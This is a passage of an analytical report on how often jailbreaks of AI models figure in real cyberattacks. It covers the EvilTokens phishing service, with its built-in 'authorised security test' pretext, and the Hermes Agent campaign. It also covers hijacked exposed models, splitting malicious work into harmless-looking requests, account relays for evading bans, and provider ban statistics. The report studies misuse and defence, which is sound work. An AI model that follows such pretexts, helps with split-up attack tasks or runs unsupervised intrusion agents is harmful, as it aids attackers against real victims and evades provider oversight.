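The Mexican intrusions can't be traced to the forum package either. The package worked in a similar way, but the digest that describes it covers January and February 2026, and the intrusions had begun in late December. The package may have circulated before Check Point's analysts saw it. Without comparing its text with the prompt used in the intrusions, the only known link is a similar technique, which two people could have thought of separately.

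### Bought services and their victims

A search found no case linking a purchased jailbreak prompt or wrapper service to a named cyberattack victim. Court files on people who bought WormGPT or similar products might contain one.

The closest case is EvilTokens, a criminal service with a jailbreak built in. *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of 'Eviltokens' AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026) reports that customers paid $1,500 to join and $500 a month. Microsoft linked the service to more than 12,000 compromised email inboxes at over 10,000 organisations. In September 2026 Microsoft took the service offline with a court's permission, and British police arrested two men Microsoft calls alleged operators. Police later released both on bail while the investigation continued.

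EvilTokens customers broke into inboxes by abusing a sign-in method meant for devices such as smart TVs and printers. The attacker starts a sign-in and sends the resulting code to the victim with a false explanation. If the victim enters the code on Microsoft's real website, the attacker gets access to the account without using the password or an AI jailbreak.

One AI model then read up to 5,000 of the victim's emails and picked out bank details, payment deadlines and who reported to whom. A second drafted fraudulent messages in the victim's writing style. Both were versions of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, hosted by the company Groq. Check Point Research found that the operators had built a jailbreak into both stages, using the familiar pretext of an authorised security test. Customers never saw the jailbreak and needed no knowledge of AI.

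This is good evidence that criminals sold a jailbreak as part of a product that harmed people, but the 12,000 inboxes can't all be counted as jailbreak victims. That figure covers every compromised inbox, and the published accounts don't show how many of them a customer used the AI stage on, or how much money anyone lost because of it. It is also unclear how much the jailbreak contributed. Llama might have summarised a stack of business emails without any pretext, though it seems more likely to refuse to write a fake payment demand. Check Point Research reports no test of either request without the jailbreak.

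The accounts of EvilTokens describe its victims only in general terms. Roberts (2026), in *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind 'EvilTokens'*, mentions real estate firms, banks and healthcare providers. Cisco Talos' *ARToken inside an EvilTokens affiliate panel targeting Microsoft 365* is more specific. Talos recovered two emails sent about four minutes apart on 20 April 2026 to someone who handled payments at an American life-sciences company. The sender posed as one of the company's real suppliers and asked about unpaid invoices.

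Talos linked these emails to a control panel that communicated with its server in the same way as EvilTokens. Its analysis of the panel describes no jailbreak, and Talos doesn't report whether the recipient fell for the emails. The case connects a commercial phishing kit to a particular company, which Talos didn't name, but provides no evidence about the AI part of the service.

Investigators at the security company Eye Security found a similar kit while responding to a real incident. They traced the internet address behind a fraudulent sign-in to a service that used AI to map a victim's invoices and payment approvals (Pieterse, 2026, *AI-powered Phishing-as-a-Service*). Pieterse reports no jailbreak and doesn't name the victim.

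Companies rarely want publicity for a break-in, so an attack may have victims even if none are named. Some do come forward. When Microsoft acted against RedVDS, another subscription service for criminals, a company called H2-Pharma and a condominium association identified themselves as victims. Technology Record's *Microsoft moves against global cybercrime service linked to millions in fraud losses* quotes Microsoft thanking both. An EvilTokens victim could also come forward, but it would need records of what the AI stage did with its emails.

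Microsoft did trace a bypass service to individual users in the Storm-2139 lawsuit, but that case concerned abusive images, not cyberattacks.

### Did attackers write their own pretexts?

The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign claimed to work for security firms, the attacker in Mexico claimed to be hunting for bugs, and EvilTokens' prompts described its models as helping with an authorised test. The similarity of these stories doesn't show that they had a common source, because claiming to do legitimate security work is the obvious lie to tell a model about hacking, and anyone can write it in a sentence.

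Anthropic published no prompts from the espionage campaign, so outsiders have nothing to compare with published or purchased ones. The attackers had built their own software to control Claude, so they could certainly have written a pretext too. In Mexico, the simple story wasn't enough, and the attacker succeeded with a longer text that somebody had prepared in advance. Operation Snowball's operator may have assembled the very long prompt used there from other people's material, and its length gives investigators plenty of wording to search for.

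It is therefore unknown in all three cases whether the attacker wrote the jailbreak, but none of the attackers clearly needed to buy one. This suggests that ending prompt sales would do little to stop capable intruders, who can write a pretext, adapt public notes and keep trying until something works.

The market probably matters more to people with less skill. A fraudster who pays for EvilTokens gets a working jailbreak without knowing that it exists, and the operators write it once for all their customers. Single prompts seem to be losing their appeal. The January-February digest describes forum users who asked for Claude jailbreaks and were told that easy public ones were gone and that new ones were expensive to develop because providers close the accounts. If so, attackers have more reason to pay for a service someone else maintains.

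Check Point Research found that most of the activity it could observe on forums came from relatively unsophisticated users, while more capable attackers left far fewer traces there. An analyst who reads only forums will therefore tend to overestimate how much attackers depend on other people's prompts.

### What software flaws can and can't tell us

Security researchers have argued for decades about whether publishing a weakness helps attackers. For software, at least, they can count how many published flaws are exploited. A publicly reported flaw normally gets a CVE number, which everyone uses to identify it, and several organisations track which of these flaws attackers exploit.

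CISA keeps the official US list of exploited flaws, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. According to *CVE Intelligence* (2026), CISA adds a flaw once there is confirmation that attackers are exploiting it, and federal agencies then have a deadline to fix it. A newer CISA directive recommends fixing the most urgent flaws within three days.

The catalogue is useful for deciding what to fix first, but it is far from complete. MITRE's *2025 KEV Insights* drew on 182 entries from the catalogue for June 2024 to June 2025. The security company VulnCheck keeps a broader list, and Garrity (2026) counted 884 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in 2025 in *State of Exploitation 2026*. VulnCheck sells this kind of information, so it benefits from a long list, but it also runs real, vulnerable machines to see what attackers do to them. In the first half of 2026, it saw attacks on those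 machines through 61 newly exploited flaws, only 12 of which were in CISA's catalogue.

#### How many published flaws attackers exploit

Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, or 1.4% of the number published in those six months. The ratio peaked at 2.7% in late 2023 and has fallen because publication has grown faster than exploitation. Compared with the previous half-year, published flaws rose by 45% and newly exploited ones by 10%.

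The 1.4% could rise, because many newly exploited flaws are years old and attackers may still turn to some of those published in 2026. The training organisation SANS estimates that about 5–7% of flaws are exploited in the wild, while CIO Dive, reporting VulnCheck's research, puts the share exploited over the past year below 1%. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of five or more, but on any of them attackers leave most published flaws alone.

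When attackers do exploit a flaw, they can do so quickly. They were using 23% of the 495 flaws by the day each was published. For all 495, the median time from publication to evidence of exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025.

#### What public exploit code adds

Public exploit code is the closest thing in software to a published jailbreak. According to CIO Dive, VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits in 2025 for about 10,500 flaws. Even if those flaws included all 884 that were first exploited that year, only about 8% of them would have been. Much of the new code came from AI models and didn't work, so the number of exploits overstates how much attackers gained.

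Attackers also exploit software flaws without a published or purchased exploit. VulnCheck reports that about a third of the flaws linked to ransomware in 2025 still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. More than half were discovered only because attackers were already using them. Check Point Research describes a flaw in LMDeploy, a program for running AI models, that attackers exploited within 12 hours of the official warning, when no public exploit was available.

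None of these counts measures how much publishing an exploit raises the odds of an attack. A fair test would compare similar flaws with and without public code. It would also have to account for the fact that researchers often write exploits for a flaw because attackers are already using it. Public code can influence an attacker's choice of target, though. Hermes Agent picked one of its targets partly because an exploit for it was popular online, but it failed to break in.

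#### Why jailbreaks are harder to count

The records for jailbreaks are too poor to assume that the 1.4% figure also applies to them. The comparison supports only the general point that publishing a jailbreak doesn't mean it will be used in an attack.

A software flaw affects particular versions of a program, so an owner can check whether a machine runs version 1.120 and install the version that fixes the flaw. A jailbreak has no version number, and the provider may change the model or its classifiers without changing the product's name.

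An attacker can use a configuration file to exploit a software flaw or to direct an agent that is working as designed. Check Point Research found flaws in Claude Code that let an attacker hide malicious settings in a shared project and run commands on a developer's computer or steal an API key. Two of the flaws have CVE numbers, and both have been fixed. The attacker in Mexico also used a configuration file, but on their own agent, which read the file as designed. The digest lists no CVE number for that method.

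Exploits and jailbreaks also leave evidence in different places. An exploit has to reach the victim's machine, where the victim or a company like VulnCheck can record it. In the first half of 2026, 79 different sources were each the first to report exploitation of at least one flaw. A jailbreak goes to the model's provider, and the victim sees only the resulting commands or emails. Every operation in Check Point's spring digest came to light through an attacker's mistake or a provider's monitoring, not the victim's own defences.

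The share of jailbreaks used in real attacks also depends on whether reworded versions count separately, since an attacker can reword a blocked jailbreak in minutes. Shen and colleagues' 1,405 jailbreaks fell into 131 groups of near-copies. Suppose ten of them, each from a different group, had turned up in real attacks. The share used would be 0.7% if every prompt counted separately and 7.6% if each group counted once.

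Rewording helps attackers, but a provider that blocks a jailbreak on its own servers protects the model for all users at once. Most software makers can't do this because each customer has to install the fix, and some take months.

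## What attackers use instead of a jailbreak

Blocking a jailbreak stops an attack only if the attacker has no alternative, and there are at least four. Attackers can pick a model that seldom refuses, run an open-weight model privately, send requests that each look harmless, or collect so many accounts that losing one hardly matters. If any of these would have given the attacker the same result in a particular incident, the jailbreak made little difference to the victim.

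### The Hermes Agent campaign

In July 2026 Unit 42 described an attacker who had several AI models to choose from. The attacker, based in the Chinese city of Zhuhai, was the Hermes Agent user whose files included a jailbreaking module. The attacker sent the agent instructions over Telegram, and the agent used a DeepSeek model to work out how to carry them out. The attacker had also set up coding tools from OpenAI and Anthropic and configured several other Chinese models.

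In the one session that Unit 42 recovered in detail, the agent began with Langflow, a program for building AI applications. It found 84 Langflow servers online, one with a vulnerable version, but the exploit depended on a setting that this server didn't use. The agent then compared ten other families of software and chose n8n, a program for automating routine office work. A search engine for internet-connected machines listed 25,209 n8n systems in China. The agent sampled about 100 of them, probed about 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. The n8n exploit needed a web form that accepted files without a login, and none of the three had one. The agent scanned more than 50 other systems without success, and the recovered log ends there.

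All the confirmed harm came from separate work that the attacker did by hand, with ordinary scanners and custom scripts. The attacker took data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, which companies use to manage remote access, and ran commands on 11 systems that used Marimo, a data analysis tool. Across both kinds of work, the attacker went after more than 460 targets, so the 14 confirmed successes are about 3% of the total. The number of targets may be higher, because the attacker had deleted one list of them before Unit 42 saw the files.

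Summaries of the case can easily attribute the manual break-ins to the AI. According to the machine-written summary in OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks*, the hacker used DeepSeek to "autonomously scan, exploit, and compromise" systems. Further down, the same page correctly notes that the autonomous attacks failed.

Unit 42 argues that the agent came close to succeeding, since targets with weaker settings would have been compromised. That is plausible, but the agent had been looking for such targets and didn't find one. Unit 42 also says the agent did hundreds of hours of manual targeting work in minutes. That estimate seems high for checking the software version on about 40 machines, which a person with a simple script could do in an afternoon.

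#### Why the attacker chose DeepSeek

Unit 42 thinks the attacker settled on DeepSeek after running into the safeguards of Western models, and this is well supported in OpenAI's case. OpenAI's safeguards blocked requests, and when the attempts continued, its systems disabled the account that OpenAI links to the campaign. This happened before Unit 42 had shared its findings.

There is no such evidence for Anthropic. The recovered history of the attacker's Claude Code sessions has only ten entries, which are connection tests, checks of the model and one request to install software. None shows Claude refusing an attack. The attacker may also have preferred DeepSeek because it was cheap, or because it was available directly, while the Western tools had to be reached through a third-party proxy.

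It is also unclear whether AI helped with the manual work. The attacker had given OpenAI's Codex full access to the folders used to develop exploits, and Unit 42 calls the overlap between those folders and the successful attacks "notable". No chat logs survive, so Unit 42 can't confirm that Codex helped. OpenAI's refusals don't rule it out, because they may have covered only some of the requests.

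### Models that seldom refuse

Recent Chinese models refused few tasks in tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers tests of two open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions), but the testers got past these refusals by asking again. The security company Irregular gave 13 attack scenarios to GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. The model refused none and completed three at least once, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

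In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic report that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it benefits from this comparison. The GLM-5.3 result differs slightly from Irregular's, since it implies that the model has some safeguards to bypass, whereas Irregular met no refusals.

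Both results can be right if the requests differed. A task on a simulated network may look to a model like a legitimate exercise, unlike a plain request to rob a named hospital. A test without refusals therefore doesn't prove that a model will help with every request. If a model's safeguards are weak, an attacker may still need a pretext, but almost any pretext will work. The operator of Operation Snowball used a very long jailbreak prompt with a DeepSeek model, but may not have needed it.

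### Open-weight models run privately

An attacker who uses a permissive model through its developer's website can still lose the account. The Hermes Agent attacker sent requests straight to DeepSeek's own service, so DeepSeek could have seen and blocked them. Someone who downloads a model and runs it privately avoids this risk. AISI points out that the developer can't withdraw a model once it has been downloaded.

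The best open-weight models are too large for most people to run at home. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, says its Kimi K3.1 Pro is in the 3-trillion-parameter class. Even at half a byte per parameter, the model would need about 1.5 terabytes of memory, nearly 50 times what a 32-gigabyte laptop has. A state agency can buy suitable hardware, but a small criminal group would probably have to rent it or use someone else's, and the owner might notice.

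Developers can try to limit misuse before they publish a model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, although the company had also trained the model specifically to find security flaws. Moonshot went further and removed cyber-related material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training while keeping general coding skills, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). In later tests, the model was still very capable at hacking, perhaps because hacking and general coding share many skills.

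Private use also removes the best evidence about jailbreaks, which is the provider's record of the prompts. Investigators then depend on the attacker leaving files exposed. If attackers move to private models, fewer jailbreaks will be recorded even if AI-assisted attacks increase.

### Requests that look harmless

Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that attackers mostly use AI models as everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting. Many of these requests need no jailbreak. For example, the Chinese group APT27 used Google's Gemini to speed up work on a program for managing a fleet of devices, including routers and mobile Wi-Fi units. Many companies need such a program, but details such as a setting that passed traffic through three devices in a row led Google's analysts to infer that this one was for a network that hides where an attack comes from.

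A large number of prompts can be suspicious even when each one looks legitimate. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published software flaws and check exploits for them. A defender might send any one of these prompts, but few defenders would send thousands.

Malware can also disguise its requests. PROMPTSPY, a malicious program for Android phones, sends Gemini a description of the victim's screen, asks for help with the geometry of the buttons, and uses the answer to tap the screen by itself. The request looks like a mathematics problem, but the prompt also gives Gemini a harmless role to play, which Google regards as a way around the safety filters. Only a test without the role could show whether the geometry questions would have worked alone.

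Better resistance to jailbreaks wouldn't help if the provider would answer each request for anyone, as with APT27's program. The provider would have to work out what the requests are for, which is harder if they arrive from different accounts.

### The trade in model access

#### Relays, pools and automatic registration

Google found that state groups and criminals now use professional tools to get large amounts of anonymous access to the best commercial models. One such tool is a relay, which receives requests from the attacker's software at a single address and forwards each one through one of many accounts or API keys. The provider therefore sees small amounts of traffic from customers who appear unrelated. UNC5673, a group that Google links to China and that has targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia, used a relay to pool accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models.

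Other tools create the accounts. Another group that Google links to China, UNC6201, tried to use a public script that supposedly registers premium accounts, passes bot checks, verifies a phone number and immediately cancels the subscription. A group with a working version could replace banned accounts almost as fast as it lost them, and use free trials to avoid paying.

In the earlier example of a 20-step intrusion, the risk of suspension after each refusal cut the attacker's chance of finishing from 95% to about 59%. Switching accounts and continuing from saved notes restores that chance to 95%. But spare accounts only reduce the disruption from bans. The model will refuse the same requests on every account, so an attacker with many accounts may still need a jailbreak. For this reason, Storm-2139 sold stolen access and a bypass together.

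Google Threat Intelligence Group suggests that providers analyse network data associated with relay services, which could let them connect accounts that look separate.

#### Hijacked models

Some attackers use models that other people are paying for. The security company Sysdig coined the term "LLMjacking" for stealing access to someone else's model. In *LLMjacking evolved*, Sysdig's Clark (2026) explains that Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware, requires no password by default. Researchers have counted about 175,000 Ollama servers open to the internet. In January 2026, Techzine reported on an operation that resold stolen model access through an online marketplace.

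In June 2026, Clark's team watched someone use an exposed server to power a tool that looks for flaws and writes exploits. The tool sent its full instructions with every request, so the researchers could read them. It requested at least seven models by name, including three commercial models and one with its refusals removed, and repeatedly described the work as an authorised test. The same text may go to every model, so a pretext in an attacker's logs doesn't show that the model would have refused without it. The tool's only targets were private systems used for practice, and Clark accepts that the tool could have a legitimate use, though stealing the computing power is still illegal.

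A more openly criminal case came to light in October 2026. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an agent that searches for unprotected models and uses them to plan and run attacks. Its operators sent their entire prompt to a decoy that the security company Symantec had set up to look like an open AI service. The prompt told the model to find new targets, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency-mining programs, and to work for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human.

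By using hijacked models, these operators avoided paying for access and risking a ban, but their prompt still contained a jailbreak. One part of the prompt presented reading secret files as routine development work, and another part was role-play. The operators still needed a jailbreak because an exposed server may connect to a company's paid account with a commercial model, which can still refuse requests.

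The case is good evidence of an attempted jailbreak (level 3) but of nothing higher, because the decoy didn't carry out the instructions and Symantec identified no victim. *Proof Over Prediction*, the security company Zenity's account of its own decoys, does report hijacked AI services running attack agents against real outside targets.

### A campaign with two models, or one

In June 2026 the security company Hunt.io found an attacker's open directory with 2,431 files, including stolen source code, exploit scripts and logs of AI sessions. Hunt.io's *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026) describes break-ins at two Taiwanese companies, an Afghan government application that handles citizens' complaints, and a Thai government system from which the attackers took employees' names and national ID numbers. The evidence of harm is strong because it comes from the attackers'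 files.

Hunt.io reports that the attackers used DeepSeek-v4-pro for reasoning and writing scripts, and Claude Code to run commands, keep sessions going and build fake login pages. Deepwatch, another security company, adds in a summary of the case that the attackers falsely told Claude it was an authorised security tester. By that account, they planned with a permissive model and jailbroke a stricter one to carry out the plan.

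This story is doubtful because Hunt.io's report, Deepwatch's main source, mentions no persona or refusals. Deepwatch may have confused this case with the 2025 espionage campaign, in which the attackers did pose as security testers, since it also lists Anthropic's report on that campaign.

The other problem is that Claude Code is a program, not a model. It normally sends requests to Anthropic's Claude, but a user can connect it to another company's model. According to DeepSeek's documentation, when Claude Code requests Claude Opus through DeepSeek's service, the response comes from deepseek-v4-pro. Hunt.io identified that same model as doing the reasoning "underneath" Claude Code. The attackers may therefore have used Claude Code without any Anthropic model, in which case none of Claude's safeguards were involved.

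The settings on the attackers' server could show where Claude Code sent its requests, and Anthropic could check its records for the sessions from 8 to 12 June. Until somebody publishes this evidence, the campaign shows that attackers used AI against real victims but not that they jailbroke Claude.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

Whether substitutes are good enough depends partly on how they compare with the leading closed models, which users can reach only through the developer. AISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the research group Epoch AI have all measured this for hacking. CAISI's results are in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), and Epoch AI's are in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The newest comparison is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, dated 8 December 2026.

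| Source | Open-weight model | Closed model it roughly matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, tests from 2025 | Models released January to September 2025 | Not named | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on short tasks, Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on simulated networks | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | The best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |
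| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, parameters in November) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4–5 months |

The estimates are close, given that the tests differ. But a gap in months doesn't show how much more a newer model can do. When progress is fast, a model five months old may be far behind. In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* placed Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, significantly below the newest closed models.

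The December test used simulated company networks with basic protections such as antivirus software. On one network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the full attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. That difference is too small to show that either model is better. AISI said that Kimi refused nothing and that "we did not need to jailbreak or modify it", as quoted by Martin (2026) in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. Each successful attack cost about $42. If failed attempts cost the same and three in ten succeed, each success would cost an attacker about $140, which is still cheap.

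Neither model completed Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, which has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two closed models from OpenAI solved it in every completed run. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking for the test. An attacker who could fully jailbreak one of them would gain an ability that no open-weight model has yet shown in AISI's tests.

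### Do safeguards on the leading models still matter?

The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that privately run models are the greater danger. He thinks no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, but private agents could help criminals with many tasks at once. On this view, blocking jailbreaks of Claude or GPT achieves little because criminals can use privately run models instead. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) gives the argument some support. In its experiments, GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, and used them to build working attacks on six recent Firefox releases. An attack took about $1,000 of computing power.

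The opposing argument is that attackers work hard to use the leading models. The groups in Google's report went to considerable trouble to reach premium models, and the attacker in Mexico kept trying to get Claude to help after it refused, despite already having GPT-4.1. People wouldn't do this if free models were just as useful to them. If attackers want the leading models because they are better, safeguards that keep attackers out reduce what they can do.

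However, attackers' preferences are weak evidence of how much the models differ. An attacker may choose Claude out of habit, or because a stolen account costs nothing and needs no hardware. Attackers' persistence also doesn't show that safeguards prevented any harm. OpenAI's systems refused requests from the Hermes Agent attacker, who still stole data from three organisations.

How much a jailbreak helps an attacker has probably changed over time. If open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind closed ones when the Mexican attack began in December 2025, they were at about the level closed models had reached in the first half of that year. The jailbreak of Claude may well have given that attacker capabilities that no free model could. A year later, someone attacking a poorly defended network has good substitutes, and a jailbreak of a leading model adds much less. Against well-defended networks,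 the results on Zero Energy suggest that the safeguards on the newest closed models still deny attackers a real advantage, at least until open-weight models catch up.

A better test would try the same attack with an open-weight model, a leading model with its safeguards off, and a leading model with its safeguards on and a skilled person trying to jailbreak it. AISI's December comparison covered only the first two, running Kimi as released and Mythos 5 without safeguards (Faisal, 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*), but a real attacker faces the third. If the jailbroken model did no better than the open-weight one, or took far longer because of refusals and bans, attackers would have little reason to use it. Testers have already made a simpler comparison by trying weaker models on the flaws behind the Fable 5 finding.

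Providers could add evidence on what attackers do after a refusal or ban. They know when they refused a request or banned an account, and victims' logs sometimes show whether the intrusion then stopped, slowed down or continued with another model. OpenAI and Unit 42 combined these records for the Hermes Agent case, but that case involved a single attacker, so it can't show what most attackers do.

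## How common the practice is

Nobody knows what share of cyberattacks involve a jailbreak. AI providers hold the prompts and victims hold the evidence of break-ins, so published figures cover only one or the other, and most describe selected cases.

The answer also depends on the total used to calculate the percentage. Suppose that 10,000 companies suffer break-ins in a year, each by a different attacker. The attackers used AI in 1,000 of these break-ins and jailbroke a model in 100 of those. They therefore used jailbreaks in 1% of all break-ins and 10% of the AI-assisted ones. If another 4,900 people jailbroke a model that year out of curiosity, 2% of all the people who jailbroke a model also broke into a company. A headline about how often criminals use jailbreaks could cite any of these percentages.

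### The 832 banned accounts

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. The researchers left out banned accounts with too little recorded detail to match against ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques, so the sample probably favours heavy users over people banned after asking for one phishing email.

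The team summarized each account's activity, picked out the techniques and matched them to the catalogue, which produced 13,873 observations. That is just under 17 per account, and the median account used Claude for 16 techniques. An observation therefore seems to mean that one account used Claude for one technique, whether or not there was a victim, so the total is not a count of attacks.

Most of the accounts used Claude for preparation. Malware development was the most common activity, with 560 accounts, and nearly two-thirds of the accounts worked on disguising files or code. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used Claude to move between machines inside a network.

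The 6.5% is a share of the accounts that Anthropic caught, banned and could describe in detail. It doesn't show how many attackers use AI in this way, because nobody knows how the accounts Anthropic missed compare. An account also isn't always one attacker. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes a propagandist in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and a reseller's account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers.

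#### The rise in risk scores

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding together the threat the user seemed to pose, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. An account can therefore score well above zero even if one part is missing. For example, someone who builds working malware but never releases it still gets points for intent and for the model's help. The researchers say the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

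The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the study to 56.1% in the second. The researchers accept that better detection may explain part of the increase. It could explain all of it if Anthropic became about 2.5 times as likely to document higher-risk users and no more likely to document low-risk ones. For example, suppose that 500 low-risk and 500 higher-risk users were active in each half of the year. If Anthropic documented 200 low-risk and 100 higher-risk users in the first half, the higher-risk share would be 33%. If it documented 200 low-risk and 255 higher-risk users in the second half, the share would be 56%, although the users themselves had not changed.

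Better detection alone could explain the rise only if Anthropic had become about two and a half times as good at catching higher-risk users, without getting better at catching other users. That is a large change for six months, so detection probably isn't the full explanation. More capable models could account for some of the rise, since the score includes the model's contribution and the same attacker may get more help from a newer model.

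Changes in what the accounts did were modest compared with the jump in scores. Use of Claude to find user accounts on a victim's system rose by 8.9%, and use for automated data theft by 6.2%, while use for developing attack tools fell by 12%. These changes fit the researchers' view that more people were using Claude during live intrusions.

#### No figure for jailbreaks

The published results don't include a count of how many of the 832 accounts used a jailbreak. Some of the 560 malware developers may not have used one, even though Anthropic's rules forbid malware. A provider can ban an account over requests that its model refused. Claude may also have answered some requests without any trick, because code that collects files from a computer looks much the same in malware as in a backup program. The number that used a jailbreak could be a small minority of the accounts or most of them.

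The choice of catalogue may explain the gap. ATT&CK lists what attackers do to computers and networks. MITRE's separate catalogue for AI, ATLAS, has an entry for jailbreaks. Google Threat Intelligence Group used that entry in its May 2026 report to classify the false stories that attackers told AI models. If Anthropic classified its banned accounts in the same way, it could publish how many had used jailbreaks without revealing any prompts.

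The study also cannot show whether jailbreaks mostly help beginners. In a shorter post about it, Anthropic reports that the least skilled users applied Claude to about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled to about 20. Because this difference is so small, a long list of techniques is weak evidence of how skilled an account's user was.

### Verizon's breach report

The American telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly report on data breaches from the victims' side. According to *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), 31% of breaches in its 2025 data began with the exploitation of a software flaw. Flaws overtook stolen credentials as the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19 years.

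Verizon's 31% measures only how the attackers got in, not whether they used AI, though the announcement's phrase "in an AI world" could suggest that AI was behind all of these breaches. The announcement also says that defenders used to have months before attackers exploited a known flaw, and that AI is shrinking this to hours. That is true of some flaws, but VulnCheck's median for the first half of 2026 was still 80 days.

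Anthropic supplied the data for the section of Verizon's report on criminal use of AI, so that section doesn't independently confirm Anthropic's figures. Guru and colleagues explain that Verizon received 11 months of records and that they later extended the same dataset to 12 months. Similar findings in the two publications therefore come mostly from the same accounts.

The trade publication TechTarget reports that section's finding that less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques. This matches the recorded intrusions, where attackers mostly used familiar methods. TechTarget also writes that attackers used AI across 15 ATT&CK techniques, as if that were the total. Guru and colleagues counted 482 techniques, with a median of 16 per account, so 15 is probably the figure for a typical attacker.

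### Anthropic's cases from December 2025 to August 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report has six named case studies in its chapter on cyber operations. None describes a user jailbreaking Claude or giving it a pretext. The table also includes a seventh case, from the chapter on surveillance, in which an Iranian user built hacking tools.

| Case | What the attackers did | Scale that Anthropic reports | Bypass or pretext described |
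|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, suspected Russian espionage | Ran phishing campaigns and automatically rebuilt malware that security products had detected | More than 20 organisations targeted, with email taken from at least eight | No |
| GTG-50014, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Searched for exposed credentials, stole data and demanded payment | Several break-ins, one of which exposed data from about 200 customers of a software provider | No |
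| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking operators, two of them students | Looked for unknown software flaws and broke into companies | About 50 organisations targeted, with data taken from at least two | No |
| GTG-50021, Russian and Ukrainian speakers | Sold fake access to Claude and stole the customers' credentials | No figure | No |
| GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal | Stole an AI vendor's keys by prompt injection, then attacked other AI companies | About 30 AI companies attacked in roughly four days | No |
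| GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist | Attacked political parties, media and their suppliers | 42 targets, with access to at least 14 | No |
| GTG-30006, an Iranian user | Built spyware and phishing pages | Tools built and tested, but no live operations seen | Yes |

The Iranian user, whose case is not in the cyber chapter, divided the work into web-development tasks that each looked harmless. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic says its safeguards performed less consistently when the user spread the work over smaller sessions. This counts as a jailbreak because Claude usually refused the requests when they were openly malicious. It reaches only level 4, where the model complies, because Anthropic saw no use against a victim.

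Anthropic's report describes no bypass in the other six cases, which is hard to interpret. The company may have left out the details to avoid helping imitators. But it doesn't seem to avoid the subject in general, since elsewhere the report describes refusals or blocked requests in at least seven cases. In one of them, a user linked to Chinese police work was refused a report, then got it by asking again.

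Claude may have done what some of these attackers asked without a jailbreak, because much of the work would look like system administration or security testing. Several groups also used public programs for automated penetration testing, which could present the job to the model as a legitimate test without the attacker typing a false story. Anthropic's account doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

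#### How choosing cases changes the picture

Anthropic says most of the cyber operations in its September report used AI to carry out or coordinate attacks directly. Among the 832 banned accounts, only 6.5% used Claude to move inside networks. The measures differ, since an agent can scan or break into a system without moving any further. Even so, a large difference is to be expected when a company selects what it calls its "most notable and novel" cases.

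News reports can make the selected cases look bigger still. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) repeats Anthropic's warning that the cases aren't typical, but also says the Russian campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations. Anthropic's figure covers every organisation that appeared in the group's planning, scouting or live operations, so some may never have been breached.

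#### No cyber cases on the newest models

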